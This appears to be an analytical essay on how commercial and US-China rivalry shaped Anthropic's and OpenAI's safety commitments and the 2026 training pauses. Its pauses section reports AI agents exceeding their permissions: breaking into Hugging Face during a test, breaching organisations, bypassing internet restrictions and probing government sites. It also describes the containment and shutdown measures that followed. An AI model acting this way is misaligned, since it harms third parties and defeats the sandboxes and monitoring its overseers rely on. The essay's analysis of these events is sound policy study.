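Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to some safeguards whatever its competitors do, but treats the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

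Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened, so it dropped the pledge because it expected to fall behind.

In two situations, the new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

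- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is when a leader cuts safety most.

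The second commitment is also less likely to apply as the number of developers grows, because it stops applying if even one of them is careless. If each competitor independently has an 80 percent chance of containing the risk, the commitment applies 64 percent of the time with two competitors but only 41 percent with four. Consolidation could therefore make Anthropic's commitment more likely to apply. Rivalry between states could have the opposite effect by adding state-backed developers abroad, or by making it harder for Anthropic to get strong evidence about them.

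OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to lower this requirement if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

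The last condition sets a minimum that depends on the least careful developer. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and a competitor released a similar system at 3, OpenAI could move from 8 to 4, provided OpenAI itself judged that the change did not add much risk.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework guarantees no particular practice for reducing risk. They reached this conclusion by examining which actions it requires and which it only encourages or allows. An internal safety group makes recommendations under the framework, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

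The two policies refer more clearly to commercial competitors than to foreign states. OpenAI's clause refers only to another developer of frontier models. In its policy, Anthropic mentions states as possible attackers or weapons makers and asks countries to harmonise their regulation, but does not describe them as rival developers. Both policies would also cover a Chinese company, so their wording does not rule out rivalry with China as a motive.

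In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) comes closer to mentioning the rivalry. It complains that government policy has shifted toward "AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that safety has gained little traction in Washington. It also says it found its own danger thresholds more ambiguous than expected, which would have been a problem even without competition. If fear of China is one reason the government avoids regulation, as the record of American debates suggests, then military rivalry affected Anthropic's policy indirectly.

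Anthropic released the policy on 24 February 2026, the day Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei about the dispute over military uses of Claude. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the company must have prepared such a complete rewrite in advance and the policy does not cover the two restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed.

Observers mostly blamed commercial pressure. The Wall Street Journal pointed to competitive pressure, an explanation that the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers too simple but not wrong. The post says that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. The company also added some obligations, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the company's reasoning about competitors.

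The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this system of voluntary pledges began to erode before governments had established a lasting alternative.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. After this, developers held back their own work much more often.

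| Date | Developer | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model | The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Paused some training and outside cyber tests for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
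| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had bypassed internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to the company |

The two companies announced the August pauses themselves. The Press Trust of India described the September bypass, though the Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported the shelved release.

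OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company tries to prevent such incidents. OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can stop the output of models used in research within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures are closely tailored to the summer's incidents, but they are less relevant to harm that a model could cause while appearing to follow its instructions.

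Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November in an essay by Amodei. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. This wait does not apply to work on alignment and security.

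*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Meanwhile, the company kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. The article accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had already described one in its share-listing prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

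METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a year's progress would match 92 weeks at the old pace even if all progress stopped for six weeks. Anthropic's actual delay affects only the first stage of training for one model.

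The commercial cost of these pauses is difficult to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier that month OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. Pausing training can free chips for customers, which may have offset some of the competitive harm.

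### Calls for a common speed limit

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and none specified what would trigger a pause or who would end it.

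Pressure from inside the companies grew after the incidents. Siddiqui mentions several resignations, as well as public warnings from former researchers. Employees set out their concerns in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The news agency ANI summarised his three steps as placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company committed to a slower pace, because that step depended on other developers.

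The US government then chose to oversee AI developers without limiting how fast they develop AI. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its terms as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The audits could lead companies to do more safety work, even without penalties for failing them.

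President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and had said a few days earlier that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News. In June, however, his Commerce Department had cited national security and used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

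Military rivalry gives the US government a reason both to restrict access to powerful models and to oppose a slowdown in development. Export controls can keep a model away from foreign users without preventing its developer from training a better one. A limit on the pace of development would also apply to the next model, so it might reduce the American lead.

Both leading companies asked for common rules again in November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to go beyond certain limits until they could monitor AI better. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a 25 percent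 probability has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

The proposal did not specify the monitoring milestone or who would check it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The newspaper adds that perplexity may miss some dangerous abilities. Developers would also need to test their models on the same texts, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

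OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the cost of its September pause to argue for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground to competitors. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared the same day, presented as the second part of his September essay. He asked for laws that would require independent tests and block models that cross capability thresholds without better safeguards. Tech Trenches reports that he also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

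A law of this kind would remove some of the commercial pressure among developers that Congress can regulate, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

### Spending on protection from theft

Some of this work protects the company and the country more than the public. In its prospectus, filed in October, Anthropic said the six-week training delay was meant to harden its models against theft. In November it gave two reasons for the delay, security and alignment. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the time went to each, and a company could describe such a delay as safety work even if it spent all of it on security.

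The threat of attacks by foreign governments influences these plans. In its policy, Anthropic promises ambitious research into protecting its models from "the world's best-resourced attackers", and its recommendations for the most capable models cover attackers backed by top-tier states. The company also cites a report in which RAND considers it currently impossible to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. According to RAND, stopping them would probably require help from national security agencies. Needing that help makes developers more dependent on the government.

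The threat of theft by foreign states has not always led to higher security standards. In May 2025, the same month it began applying one of its security standards, Anthropic exempted the standard from having to stop sophisticated insiders, including employees working for a foreign state. The company argued that the dangers its models posed at the time, such as helping amateurs make weapons, did not require protection against those insiders. A government worried about losing the American lead might disagree, because a rival state could benefit from a stolen model even if the model was useless to terrorists.

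Security work can also take staff and time from other safety work. The safety index does not measure whether this happens, because protection from theft is not one of its six graded areas. But some measures serve both purposes. For example, cutting off internet access during training makes it harder for a model to escape and for a foreign spy to copy it.

Cooperation between developers could lower the cost of protection against theft. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers in a credible common safety system would not need to guard against theft by each other. Rivalry between states makes it harder to extend such a system to China, so American developers would still have to pay for protection against Chinese spies.

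Even theft by a foreign rival is partly a commercial matter. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of collecting its models' answers could use those answers to win customers, and a developer would want to stop that even without military rivalry.

### What rivalry explains

Most of the pauses came in the second half of 2026. The incidents explain that timing better than rivalry with China does, because the rivalry existed both before and after the Hugging Face attack. Each of the August and September decisions followed a specific failure, and OpenAI's new safeguards address those failures.

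Two of Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern less well. It held back Mythos before the Hugging Face attack because of what the model could do. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The November delay did not follow a specific incident either, although it came after months of public pressure and a few weeks after METR's finding that development had sped up.

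The pauses also went further than the written policies required. Anthropic had no clear lead in November, and not all of its competitors had shown they could contain catastrophic risk, so its policy did not require a delay. The February rewrite therefore affected the company's conduct in 2026 less than critics might have expected, though it may matter more when a pause would last longer than six weeks.

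Amodei says that only a few months usually separate American developers from each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only 12 to 23 percent of a six- to 12-month lead over China. These figures suggest that commercial competition among American developers limits short delays more than competition with China does. A year-long pause would use up the entire lead over China, even if every American company took part.

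This fits how Amodei uses the two kinds of rivalry. He calls a complete pause undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but supports slowing down while the United States is ahead. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for using part of the lead for safety. However, a government might fear a small loss of military advantage more than a company fears a larger loss of sales.

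Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral have all had agreements with armed forces, and they average about 1.6 on the safety index. The other four developers average about 0.9. This difference does not show that military work improves safety, because three large American companies account for most of it. The index also counts military use among its possible harms, so a military contract can directly lower a company's grade.

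The military customers do not seem to choose suppliers for their safety work. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, yet SpaceX, which owns xAI, is one of the Pentagon's suppliers for classified networks. Mistral has the lowest score and supplies the French armed forces. Neither fact proves that military demand made these companies less careful.

Pausing is not consistently linked to military contracts either. OpenAI paused while it was working for the Pentagon, and Anthropic paused after the Pentagon had banned it. Meta, which is not among the eight classified suppliers, also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to a September report by ETV Bharat. With so few companies, one or two different decisions could reverse the pattern.

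The institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that weakened their pledges to pause, and says the same four reversed bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Military ambitions may have contributed to both changes. But xAI and Mistral sought defence work without having comparable bans to reverse, so the overlap may simply reflect which companies had made promises. The four companies that reversed bans also faced growing commercial competition in those years.

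The companies increasingly mention commercial and national competition together. OpenAI's November proposal treats commercial competition, national interests and the interests of humanity as separate considerations, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The proposal does not assign them weights. Anthropic's executives also have to satisfy shareholders while arguing that the United States should stay ahead of China, and both aims favour faster development.

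The clearest evidence would come from a decision in which commercial and military competition favored different choices. For example, a developer far ahead of its American competitors but level with a Chinese one would have little commercial reason at home to rush, though it might still compete with the Chinese company for customers abroad. No leading American developer has been in that position since 2025. Records of internal decisions could also help if they showed whether executives shortened a test because of a competitor's product launch or a warning about China. The accord's auditors might eventually see such records, but its reported terms do not require them to publish their findings.
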